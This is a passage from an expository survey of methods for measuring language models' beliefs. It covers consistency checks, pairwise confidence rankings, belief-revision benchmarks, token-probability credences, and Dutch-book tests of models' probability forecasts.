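All of this coding assumes that a yes expresses what the model believes. When people assert something, they normally present themselves as believing it, which is why Moore's sentences sound absurd as assertions. But a person who guesses yes in a quiz doesn't present themselves as believing the answer. The same may be true of a model that has to answer with one word.

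In their October 2026 study of Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues also examined how the models handle this connection between assertion and belief. They described twelve situations that varied in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. For each situation, the models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Most ratings fitted the rule that people should assert only what they believe. For example, if Robin had evidence that a glass walkway was safe but believed that it wasn't, the models rated her as likely to say that it was unsafe.

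Zheng and colleagues then reversed the task and asked which situation Robin was probably in, given what she had said. The models' answers often conflicted with their earlier ratings. With reasoning on, they accepted between 27 and 58%, depending on the model family, of the situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin would not have said the paradoxical sentence.

So the models have learned a good deal about how assertion relates to belief, but they don't apply it consistently, even to someone else. A model that applied the rule perfectly to Robin could still answer "yes" itself as a guess, as part of a role, or because "yes" usually follows such a question. Philosophers also dispute whether a language model can assert anything. A tester can avoid part of this dispute by treating a "yes" as evidence of belief rather than as an assertion, but then needs the other checks to show that the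 evidence is good.

### Repairing inconsistent answers

*BeliefBank* (2021) was an early attempt to give a model a consistent set of beliefs. An earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes how it works. The system leaves the model unchanged and stores its raw answers in a separate memory, where a constraint solver flips answers that clash strongly with others. The system can also ask the model again, with related answers from the memory in the prompt.

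The solver is a weighted MaxSAT solver, according to Cheng and colleagues. It gives each answer and constraint a weight and looks for the combination that violates the least total weight. Suppose a model answers that the bakery is open, that if it is open its lights are on, and that its lights are off. Flipping any one of these answers makes the set consistent. If the weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, the solver flips the answer about the lights, but with different weights it might have flipped the one about the bakery. The repaired set is consistent either way, so its consistency is no evidence that the model already believed the lights were on. Asking the model again has a similar problem, because if the new prompt states that the bakery is open, the model may just be reasoning from that premise.

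Huang and colleagues apply a similar repair to newer models. Their program asks the model about a conclusion and its negation. If only one verdict is definite, even after the program asks again, the program infers the other from it. If two definite verdicts clash, the program prompts the model to choose between them. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the Claude system also gave definite verdicts on more open conclusions (21, up from 13), so the repair removed contradictions partly by creating verdicts where there should have been none.

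Training a model for consistency changes the model, so its later answers don't show what it believed before. Yoon and colleagues trained models not to repeat an answer when the question was negated. The more confident a model had been in its original answer, the further it was trained to shift away from it. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains models to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and distinguishes models that are always wrong in the same way from models whose wrong answers vary with the wording. After training, a model may have a stable belief that it lacked before, or it may just have learned to give matching answers.

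### When consistent answers support a belief

Suppose a model answers yes when asked, in several wordings and contexts, whether the bakery is open, and no when asked whether it is not open. It also accepts the obvious consequences, and it gives all these answers even when "I don't know" is an option. A model that habitually said yes would have said yes to the negation too, and a guess would probably have changed between contexts. The simplest description is that the bakery is open in every world the model hasn't ruled out. This supports attributing a categorical belief to the model, at least in Hofweber and colleagues' sense of revealed belief, but the model could still be consistently answering contrary to what it believes.

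A single contradiction is much weaker evidence. It shows that no non-empty set of worlds fits the answers as the tester coded them, but the cause may be the wording, the answer options or the sampling. If the contradiction remains after the tester changes all three, the model either has conflicting beliefs or has no settled belief on the question.

A model with coherent credences can still contradict itself over a long list of yes-or-no questions, as with the twenty shops. Small sets of questions are therefore a better test of whether its categorical beliefs conflict.

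## Experiments on the ordering of beliefs

A model can hold one belief much more firmly than another even though both pass every yes-or-no test. Testers can look for such differences by asking the model to compare its beliefs, or by giving it information that conflicts with something it accepts and checking which beliefs it keeps. The two methods can give different orderings, because on Gärdenfors's account an agent may be more confident in the less entrenched of two beliefs.

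### Comparing answers in pairs

When people ask a language model for a number, it often gives the same one. GPT-4, for example, rated its confidence at exactly 0.9 on half of the questions in 12 datasets, so its ratings couldn't show which of those answers it was surer of. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, asked for comparisons instead. They used five models from 2023 and 2024 and 14 multiple-choice tests, with 250 questions from each test:

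1. The model answers every question.
2. The testers pair each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random.
3. The model sees both questions with its own answers, and says which one it is more confident it answered correctly.
4. An algorithm turns the choices into a score for each question.

The algorithms come from the ranking of players in games. In the Bradley-Terry model, each question $i$ has a positive score $s_i$, and the probability that it "wins" against question $j$ is

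$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A program then finds the scores that best fit the model's choices. The Elo system, used to rate chess players, starts with equal scores and adjusts them after each match, making larger changes when the result is surprising. Another algorithm, TrueSkill, also records how uncertain each score is.

To judge the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues supposed that the model could leave some questions unanswered, starting with those it was least confident about. If the ordering is good, accuracy on the remaining questions rises as the model skips more of them. Their measure averages this accuracy over every possible cut-off. The table shows the gains from comparisons, in percentage points, over a single rating from 0 to 1 and over a combination of 15 sampled answers and ratings:

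| Model | Gain over a single rating | Gain over repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Some of the gain over single ratings probably comes from ties. Shrivastava and colleagues broke ties between equal ratings at random, so any method that can distinguish between the many answers rated 0.9 has an advantage. A model can often pick which of two answers is more likely to be right even when it rates them equally, so comparisons capture part of its ordering that ratings leave out.

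Much of the ordering may come from how hard the questions look, which a model can judge without any firm belief about the answers. In one variation, GPT-4o saw the questions without its answers and had to say which was harder for it to answer correctly. The average score fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, not far below the 84.0% for single ratings. Asking GPT-4o to reason before it compared two answers lowered the score slightly, to 86.8%.

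Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the final scores so that the lowest in a set is 0 and the highest is 1. The scores are therefore not credences, because a model that is nearly certain of all its answers would still get a 0 for one of them.

### Looking for cycles

A model's comparisons form a cycle if it is more confident in answer 1 than in answer 2, more confident in 2 than in 3, and more confident in 3 than in 1. No ordering or set of credences fits a cycle. Shrivastava and colleagues mention "occasional circular preferences" in their data, and use algorithms that produce a good ordering despite them.

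These algorithms can hide cycles completely. Suppose a language model prefers answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each in nine out of ten repetitions. Every answer then wins ten of its twenty comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. A language model equally confident in all three answers would produce the same scores. The tester can distinguish the two cases only by comparing the predicted win rates, which are all 0.5, with the observed rate of 0.9.

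Random pairing also makes cycles hard to find. With 250 questions and 15 comparisons for each, a tester covers at most 12% of the pairs, and fewer than one in 500 sets of three questions has all three comparisons. To look for cycles, it is better to choose a small number $n$ of claims and ask about every pair. If claim $i$ wins $w_i$ of its comparisons, the number of cycles of three is

$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

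This works because any three claims that don't form a cycle include exactly one that beats the other two. Twenty claims form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A model that chose at random would produce 285 cycles on average.

Some cycles don't show that a model lacks an ordering:

- **Noise.** If a model has a perfect ordering but picks the wrong claim in 10% of comparisons, 9% of the sets of three will form cycles. Repeating each comparison and using the majority answer removes most of these.
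- **Position.** A model that always picks the first claim it sees will produce a cycle if the tester asks about 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1. The tester should present each pair in both orders.
- **Ties.** A model that is equally confident in three claims has to choose arbitrarily if the prompt doesn't allow ties, and its choices may form a cycle. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest allowing ties in future prompts.

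They also suggest an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal eliminates every cycle. They propose it to improve scores, but the size of that set would also measure how far a model's comparisons are from forming a consistent ordering.

When no claim in a set entails another, a cycle is the only inconsistency that comparisons between them can have, so finding no cycles is only weak evidence of a consistent ordering. A stricter test would include claims that entail others, such as "the bakery is open" and "the bakery is open and its lights are on", because no consistent ordering puts the second above the first.

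### Revising supplied premises

Most revision experiments give the model a set of premises, ask for a conclusion, change the premises and ask again. In an early example, *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models on their Belief-R dataset and found that the models generally struggled to revise their conclusions appropriately.

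The dataset draws on a finding that people withdraw some inferences when they hear an additional premise. Suppose someone learns that a bakery is open, and that if it is open, its lights are on. They conclude that the lights are on. They then learn that if the power is working, the lights are on. Many people now hesitate, because the power might be out. But on the logician's reading of "if", the first two premises still entail that the lights are on, and AGM would require the agent to keep that conclusion. A model that keeps such a conclusion may be reading the premises strictly instead of failing to revise.

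Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, avoids this problem by changing one premise so that the new correct answer is clear. The change can add support for a conclusion, add a fact that defeats it, remove its support, or add something irrelevant. Among the cases where the first answer was correct, Dhanda distinguishes two errors, *inertia* (keeping an answer that should change) and *over-flip* (changing one that should stay the same).

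Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of the questions correctly before the change and 47% afterwards, with an inertia rate of 60%. It was always right when the change added support, and always wrong when the change removed support or added a defeating fact. Qwen3-0.6B answered "Uncertain" to everything after the change, which is the only reason it looked more flexible. Phi-4-mini did much better, at 95% before and 85% after. Dhanda tested only four small models, on 20 or 30 cases each, so the exact rates mean little. It is also unclear how much of the error comes from revision, because the model saw the full revised set of premises and could have ignored its first answer and started again. If a model also fails when it sees the revised premises in a fresh conversation, the problem is its reasoning.

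*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests the AGM postulates directly, on 2,400 synthetic scenarios and seven models. According to its abstract, all the models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. The high rates of Success are unsurprising, since a model can satisfy Success by repeating the latest statement in the prompt. Violations of Inclusion are more informative, because a model can violate it only when the news is compatible with its beliefs, by drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from those beliefs and the news together.

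Under repeated revision, the models kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better than ordinary chat models at single revisions but got worse faster over several. Accumulating errors don't explain this, because a model that gets 95% of single revisions right should get about 77% of five-revision sequences right, compared with about 59% for a model that gets 90% of single revisions right. Something else must go wrong for these reasoning models in longer sequences. Both date from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

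### Whether AGM-Bench tests the AGM postulates

*AGM-Bench* describes Preservation as "stability of unrelated beliefs". This is not the AGM postulate, which requires an agent to keep *all* its beliefs, related or not, if the news is compatible with them. Baltag and colleagues note that Vacuity may itself be called Preservation. *AGM-Bench* lists Vacuity and Preservation separately, so it presumably means something different by Preservation. The two requirements apply to different cases:

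| The model believes | It learns | Preservation in AGM | Stability of unrelated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bakery is open (no view on the lights) | the lights are off | must still believe the bakery is open | requires nothing, because the lights are relevant |
| the bakery is open, the café is open | the bakery is closed | requires nothing, because the news contradicts a belief | must still believe the café is open |

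Stability of unrelated beliefs is closer to Parikh's principle that news about one subject should not change beliefs about others. This standard is reasonable, but a model can violate it and still satisfy all eight AGM postulates, which allow an agent to forget a great deal. The standard can also conflict with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates that *AGM-Bench* also tests, because C2 sometimes requires an agent to give up an unrelated belief. Counting every lost unrelated belief as damage would then penalize a model for following C2.

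A model could also satisfy all six single-step postulates on *AGM-Bench*'s list without having an ordering, because the list leaves out the two supplementary postulates, which guarantee that an agent's choices between worlds form a single ordering. Without them, an agent that learns that the actual world is one of two may choose $w_2$ over $w_3$, $w_3$ over $w_4$, and $w_4$ over $w_2$. The postulate C1 would rule out this cycle. It requires that learning $\varphi$ and then "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" has the same result as learning "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" at once, and together with the basic postulates it implies the supplementary ones. The tests of repeated revision could therefore be more informative about an ordering than the single-step tests, if they include C1 and its scores are reported separately.

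### Tracking hypotheses through a conversation

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which evidence arrives over several turns and the model has to list the hypotheses that are still possible. In one of its two tasks, the hypotheses are rules for sequences of three numbers, such as "each number is larger than the last" or "the sum is greater than 10". Suppose the model learns that 3, 8, 1 breaks the hidden rule. The sum is 12, so this rules out the second hypothesis but not the first. If a later message corrects the evidence to say that 3, 8, 1 follows the rule, the second hypothesis becomes possible again and the first is ruled out. In the other task, the hypotheses are faults in an electric circuit and the evidence is instrument readings.

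Xu and colleagues look for three failures. A model may change its list after redundant evidence that rules out nothing (failed stay), fail to change it correctly after a correction (failed update), or get it wrong only when someone adds irrelevant remarks (failed isolation). The rates for Qwen3.5-9B were:

| Failure | Number rules | Circuit faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Failed update | 60.0% | 62.7% |
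| Failed isolation | 83.7% | 95.4% |

A case counts as a failure if any of three runs fails, so a rate of 47% means that about 19% of single runs fail, if the runs are independent. In a smaller pilot study of number rules with irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%. Failed updates became more common when more turns separated the faulty evidence from its correction. Instructions to keep track of the valid evidence and re-examine every hypothesis didn't reliably help, and they raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of failed updates on the number rules from 60% to 69%.

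These scores concern belief sets, not orderings. When given a correction, the model should replace the faulty evidence and work out again which hypotheses remain, much as an agent with a belief base would. The model never has to decide which of two beliefs to give up, because the correction identifies the faulty evidence.

Xu and colleagues also stopped the conversations at various turns and asked the models to rank all the hypotheses. In cases of failed update, a hypothesis that the correction had brought back often stayed low in the ranking. In cases of failed stay, a supported hypothesis fell in the ranking although nothing had counted against it. Sometimes a model ranked a supported hypothesis first but left it off its list of possible ones. This breaks the basic link between categorical and ordinal belief, in which the worlds an agent finds most plausible determine its belief set. The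 list and the ranking were supposed to measure the same state, so either at least one of them measured it badly or the model had no single state to measure. Rewarding models for correct lists during training made such mismatches less common.

### Supplied premises and the model's own beliefs

In all these experiments, the tester supplied the premises, so the answers show at most how a model revises a description of an imaginary situation. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) also studies revision in logic problems, where premises are added or retracted over several turns.

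Supplied premises usually come without an ordering too. If a prompt states that the bakery is open and that an open bakery has its lights on, and later adds that the lights are off, AGM permits the model to give up either of the first two statements. A benchmark that accepts only one of these choices needs a further assumption, for instance that general rules take priority over particular facts. A model that makes the other choice does not follow that assumption, but its revision may still be consistent.

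The wording of the new information also matters. A model told "The bakery is closed" is being asked to accept a claim, whereas a model told "Assume that the bakery is closed" is only being asked to reason from one, which it can do perfectly without changing any belief. There are also two ways to make the assumption. Someone who can see that the lights are on might say "If the bakery is closed, somebody left the lights on" or "If the bakery were closed, the lights would be off." Both answers are sensible, and they correspond to different theories of belief change.

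When the tester asserts something false about the real world, the model's best response may be to reject it. Doing so violates Success, but only because AGM assumes what Almeida and Casals call "full epistemic deference to new inputs". BeliefTrack's tests of irrelevant remarks assume the opposite, that the model should ignore whatever doesn't count as formal evidence. Of the types of remark that Xu and colleagues tried, appeals to an authority to override the evidence did the most damage. But in ordinary conversation an expert's disagreement is often good evidence, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that filters out too much could stop responding to legitimate corrections.

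### Starting from what the model already accepts

A tester has to start from a model's own answers to learn how the model orders its beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change between a model's answer to a question with no preceding context and its answer after a long context, such as a discussion with another agent that tries to persuade it, or reading it did for some other purpose. The paper makes the same comparison for the model's choice of actions. If a context changes one answer but not another, that suggests an order between them, although the context may have been more relevant to the first.

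*Epistemology of Language Models* (2024) comes closer to Gärdenfors's idea of entrenchment. It presents an observation that seems to contradict a general scientific fact, along with two explanations, one that denies the fact and one that protects it by mentioning a special condition. For example, if water boils at 90 °C, one explanation might deny that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, while the other might say that the kettle was on a mountain. In a related task, the model chooses which statement to modify. A model that consistently protects the general facts behaves as if they were more entrenched. But it may just have learned that good scientific explanations preserve general facts, without being any more reluctant to give up those facts itself.

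Dies and colleagues tested whether beliefs with similar probabilities can differ in firmness. To measure the firmness of a belief $P$, they consider each other claim $x$ that the model doesn't disbelieve. The graded stability of $P$ is the proportion of these claims for which the probability of $P$ given $x$ stays above the belief threshold. In their example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They estimated these probabilities with probes on 12 open models, for claims about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. In the typical model, a belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

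Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each belief three times. On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This is some evidence for a second kind of strength besides probability, but it is not strong, because the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the combinations. Probes also measure probability imperfectly, so two beliefs with the same reading may differ in probability, and the stability score may pick up that difference. The simulated user disagreed with each belief but gave no specific evidence against it. Movement in either direction counted, so a belief that became stronger under challenge was recorded as having moved.

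A more direct test would use the definition of entrenchment. The tester finds two claims that the model accepts in fresh conversations, tells the model that at least one of them is false, and checks which one it keeps. The tester can make this message true by picking a pair in which at least one claim is false, which avoids penalising the model for rejecting false information. Repeating the test with every pair from a larger set would show whether the choices form cycles. The set can contain at most one true claim if all the messages are to be true.

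### Separating entrenchment from probability

An ordering that passes these tests could still be an ordering by probability. The rule for conjunctions can distinguish entrenchment from probability, because a conjunction is as entrenched as its least entrenched conjunct but usually less probable than that conjunct.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that the bakery is open, 0.9 that the café is open and 0.85 that the florist is open, and treats the three as independent. It ranks the claim about the florist below the other two. The tester then asks about "the bakery and the café are both open". The model's credence in this conjunction is 0.81, so if its ordering follows probability, the conjunction ranks below the claim about the florist. If its ordering follows the rule for entrenchment, the conjunction ranks above that claim, because both conjuncts do. With ten shops in the conjunction,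 each with a credence of 0.9, the model's credence in it would fall to 0.35, so small measurement errors wouldn't affect the result.

The two formats also predict different revisions. An agent with this entrenchment ordering that learns that at least one of the three shops is closed gives up only the belief about the florist. An agent that conditionalizes on the same information ends up with a credence of about 0.68 in each of the first two claims and 0.52 in the third, so at a belief threshold of 0.8 it gives up all three beliefs.

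The test has two weaknesses. If the claims are not independent, as when shops on the same street all close for the same holiday, the conjunction may be more probable than calculated. And a model may rank a long conjunction highly just because it does not account for length. The tester can partly check for this by comparing the conjunction with each of its parts, since ranking the conjunction above any part violates both formats.

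Ranking functions follow the same rule and also assign numbers to beliefs. No published study appears to have fitted them to a language model's answers. The nearest work, *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026), reports six experiments in which people rated how strongly they disbelieved various claims, with 0 for no disbelief. The first two, with 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory, used everyday topics such as the September weather in an American city. The participants mostly followed the rule against disbelieving both a claim and its negation, except in a task about a lottery.

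However, Go and Anderson found that the participants averaged the two ratings instead of following the rule that the rank of a disjunction is the lower of the two ranks. Someone who disbelieves "rain" with strength 1 and "snow" with strength 3 should disbelieve "rain or snow" with strength 1, but averaging gives 2. They then disbelieve "rain or snow" more than "rain", which also contradicts probability theory, because a disjunction is at least as likely as each of its parts. A language model could fail in the same way, so a tester should not assume that its answers follow one format or the other.

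Repeating these experiments with a language model would be easy, but the numbers would be hard to interpret. If a model rates its disbelief in one claim as 4 and in another as 2, this doesn't show that the first disbelief is twice as firm. Hild and Spohn's method for measuring how much firmer one disbelief is than another relies on how an agent gives up several beliefs in succession, and the experiments on repeated revision suggest that models often do this inconsistently.

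## Experiments with token probabilities, stated probabilities and answer frequencies

Comparisons can show that a model is surer of one claim than of another, but they don't give a numerical credence for either. To get a number, testers can use the token probability of an answer such as "Yes", the frequency of that answer over repeated calls, or a probability that the model states.

### Why the three measures differ

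Suppose a tester asks a model whether a bakery is open, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer, and the model gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.75. In 100 calls at temperature 1, about 75 answers will be "Yes", though the number could easily fall anywhere from 67 to 83 by chance. A lower temperature would raise the share of "Yes" answers. If the tester then asks how likely it is that the bakery is open, the model may write "80%".

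For one-word answers at temperature 1, with sampling from all tokens, the answer frequency approaches the token probability as the number of calls grows. The two measures can differ if the model reasons before it answers. The token probability of "Yes" may be 0.99 after one chain of reasoning and 0.01 after another. If 70% of the chains lead to the higher probability, the answer frequency is about 0.7, although the token probability is not near 0.7 in any single call.

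Lei and Cooper (2026) also report, in *Elicitation Matters*, that models predicting many values of an unknown function in one reply could assign high token probabilities to each value and still produce different values in the next run.

A stated probability depends on how the model uses numbers in text. GPT-4 often rates its confidence at exactly 0.9, which is unsurprising for a written number because people favour round ones. It would be odd for credences to equal exactly 0.9 so often. The stated number can also vary between calls, so the tester has to decide whether to use the average or the most common reply.

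### From assent to credence

A token probability belongs to a word and a credence belongs to a proposition, so a tester needs a rule that connects them. Hofweber and colleagues base theirs on what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The idea is that the more strongly a model believes $p$, the more likely it is to assent when someone asks whether $p$ is the case. The probability of "Yes" alone would be too low, because the model can also assent with "Sure" or "Indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all assenting replies to "Is it the case that $p$?", which gives $as(p)$, and of all dissenting replies, which gives $ds(p)$. Some replies do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. To leave these out, they define the credence as

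$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

For "Is it the case that the bakery is open?", the probabilities might be:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 |
| Other assenting replies | 0.14 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| Other dissenting replies | 0.02 |
| Everything else | 0.30 |

The credence is $0.56/0.70 = 0.8$. Listing every assenting reply is difficult, so Hofweber and colleagues also suggest a "Yes-No approximation", which counts only "Yes" and "No". Here it gives $0.42/0.54$, or about 0.78.

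The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. If the model is equally likely to assent and dissent when the tester asks whether the bakery is *not* open, its credence that the bakery is not open is 0.5, and the two credences add up to 1.3. Hofweber and colleagues would count this against the model's rationality, not against the formula. That conclusion is justified only if the formula measures credences accurately. For example, if a model tends to begin its replies with "No" whatever the question, its measured credences in a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1 even if its beliefs are coherent.

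Keeling and Street reject the formula because it ignores relevant replies other than "yes" and "no". A reply such as "triangle" has no bearing on whether the bakery is open, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" express attitudes to the claim, just as "yes" and "no" do. Suppose a model replies "Probably not" with probability 0.90, "Yes" with 0.08 and "No" with 0.02. The formula assigns it a credence of 0.8 that the bakery is open, although the model answers "Probably not" or "No" with probability 0.92.

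Hofweber and colleagues exclude phrases such as "I am certain" from their formula for credence. They want to check whether a model that writes "I am certain" really has a high credence, and the check would be circular if the phrase itself raised the measured credence. This is a good reason, but the exclusion makes the formula unreliable for models that hedge a lot. Including the hedges is also difficult, because a word like "probably" has a token probability and also expresses a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

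They also object that token probabilities change with the wording of the question. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" are about the same proposition, but a model can assign "Yes" a different probability after each. A tester could average over many wordings, but would need a reason to think the average tracks the model's credence.

Answer frequencies have both problems too. Even at the settings that Keeling and Street recommend (temperature 1, with sampling from all tokens), the frequency of a one-word answer estimates its token probability, which is still the probability of a word rather than of a proposition. Many users also can't choose the settings. When Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected forecasts for *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they could not set the temperature of the Claude and GPT-5.6 models.

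### Probability identities

A tester can check whether a model's numbers fit together without first proving that they are its credences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used identities, which are sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. Two of them are

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B) - P(A \vee B) = 0$$

$$P(A) + P(B \wedge \neg A) - P(A \vee B) = 0$$

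They took 24 pairs of events, half about the English weather and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probability of each event and of their combinations. In one weather pair, for example, event $A$ was that a random day in 2025 would be rainy, and event $B$ was that it would be cold.

None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. Their errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Identities with as many plus signs as minus signs, such as the first one above, came out near zero on average. Those with more plus signs came out too high, and the error grew with the imbalance.

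One explanation is the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. It assumes that someone has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$ for an event but can't read it off directly. They draw $N$ samples from it and combine these with a prior expectation centred on 0.5, whose strength is $\beta$. Their average report is then

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the average report is $0.8\theta + 0.1$, so every report is a little closer to 0.5 than the underlying probability:

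| Event | Underlying probability | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| rainy | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| rainy and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| cold but not rainy | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| rainy or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The underlying probabilities satisfy both identities. The reports satisfy the first, since $0.42 + 0.50 - 0.26 - 0.66 = 0$, but not the second, where the sum is $0.42 + 0.34 - 0.66 = 0.10$. The average reports for "rainy" (0.42) and "not rainy" (0.58) add up to 1, so a tester who asked only about claims and their negations would miss this distortion.

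Zhu and Griffiths submitted each prompt five times and found that a model's answers varied more when their average was near 0.5 than when it was near 0 or 1, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the data about equally well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they conjecture that it parallels training on next-word prediction. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) addresses the same general question.

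A model with coherent credences can therefore give incoherent reports if the reports distort those credences. A tester can look for a distortion by fitting one correction to some of the reports and checking whether it also makes the others coherent. In the weather example, subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 recovers every underlying probability. The tester must use the same correction for every report, because separate adjustments could make any set of numbers coherent. Smolin and Wilder also infer one hidden number from many outputs, rather than equating belief with a single report.

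### Dutch books from a model's forecasts

A set of probabilities can satisfy a few chosen identities and still be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar test all the reported probabilities at once by calculating the largest guaranteed profit from betting against them. With the total stake limited to one unit, a profit of 0.01 means that the probabilities could be made coherent by changing each one by at most one percentage point.

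Andrews and Sarkar used share prices because they make it easy to generate events with known logical relations. Each prompt showed a model 60 daily returns of an unnamed share, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return, $z$. Three cut-offs (−1, 0 and 1) divide the possible returns into four ranges. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "$z$ is below −1" or "$z$ is not below −1". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 pairs of a share and a date, with 15 models.

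In one case, a model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| $z$ is between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| $z$ is between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| $z$ is between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The two smaller ranges make up the larger one, so their probabilities should add up to its probability, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a bet on each smaller range and sell a third of a bet on the larger one. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, and the trader keeps a third of the difference, about 0.011.

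The average profit was 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would have an average profit of 0.25, so the Mistral model did only slightly better. GPT-OSS-120B was usually close to coherent, though its profit was at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases.

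The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. This fits the accuracy argument for coherence, but it doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Some of the models also finished training after the dates in question, so they may have memorized the outcomes.

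Richer logical relations made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events about two shares. In some sets, but not others, the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events, as "A falls sharply and B rises" and its counterparts add up to "A falls sharply". The profit was about 0.001 higher in the sets where they did, and the corresponding difference for two successive days was about 0.002. Both kinds of set had the same number of questions, so that number can't explain the difference.

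Random variation doesn't explain much of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence either. For 95% of questions, it gave the same number in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only modestly. Keeling and Street's worry that a stated probability is the result of a random draw therefore matters little for this model on these questions. But a number that hardly varies can still be a distorted report of a credence.

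### How the prompt changes the numbers

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, most of which should not affect the forecast. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, including one that mentioned a morning coffee. The most harmful included an expression of optimism and a guess of 70% from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. At worst, such notes increased the profit about tenfold.

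A remark like "my gut says the probability is around 70%" can make a model's answers incoherent by pulling them all towards 0.7. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 0.3 and its negation 0.7, and the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7. The event's probability rises to 0.34 while its negation's stays at 0.7, so they sum to 1.04 instead of 1. The remark might be weak evidence for the event or for its negation, but it can't be evidence for both.

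GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt included the share of past returns in each range, but much less coherent when it had to count those returns itself and use the proportions as a starting point. Naming the company and adding a news headline also reduced coherence. Such information may still improve a forecast, so the prompt that produces the most coherent answers may not be the best one for finding out what a model believes about a company.

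Asking about all 14 events in one prompt made the incoherence almost disappear. When a model can see the whole list and the numbers it has already written, it can make the later ones fit. The coherence may therefore come from calculation done while answering, rather than from coherent credences that the model already had and that separate questions measured badly.

Lei and Cooper gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its value at other points, either in separate prompts or in a single list. The lists were more internally coherent but less faithful to the points the models had seen. Warning the models that the points did not determine a unique curve made the separate predictions spread out more where the curve was more uncertain, but had a much weaker effect on the lists.

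Lei and Cooper also varied the description of the curve in the prompt. A correct description of the curve's type improved the predictions, and an incorrect one made them worse. They compare these descriptions to a prior, because the descriptions shift predictions while the observed points stay the same. It is reasonable for predictions to shift after a relevant description, because it provides information about the curve, unlike a remark about coffee.

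A stated probability therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives 0.82 for "the bakery is open" and 0.30 for "the bakery is closed" when asked separately, but 0.75 and 0.25 when asked about both together. Neither pair is automatically the model's real credences. The separate answers show what a user who asks one question will get, which matters in deployment, while the joint answers show what the model produces when it can compare related claims.

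### Measuring updates on evidence

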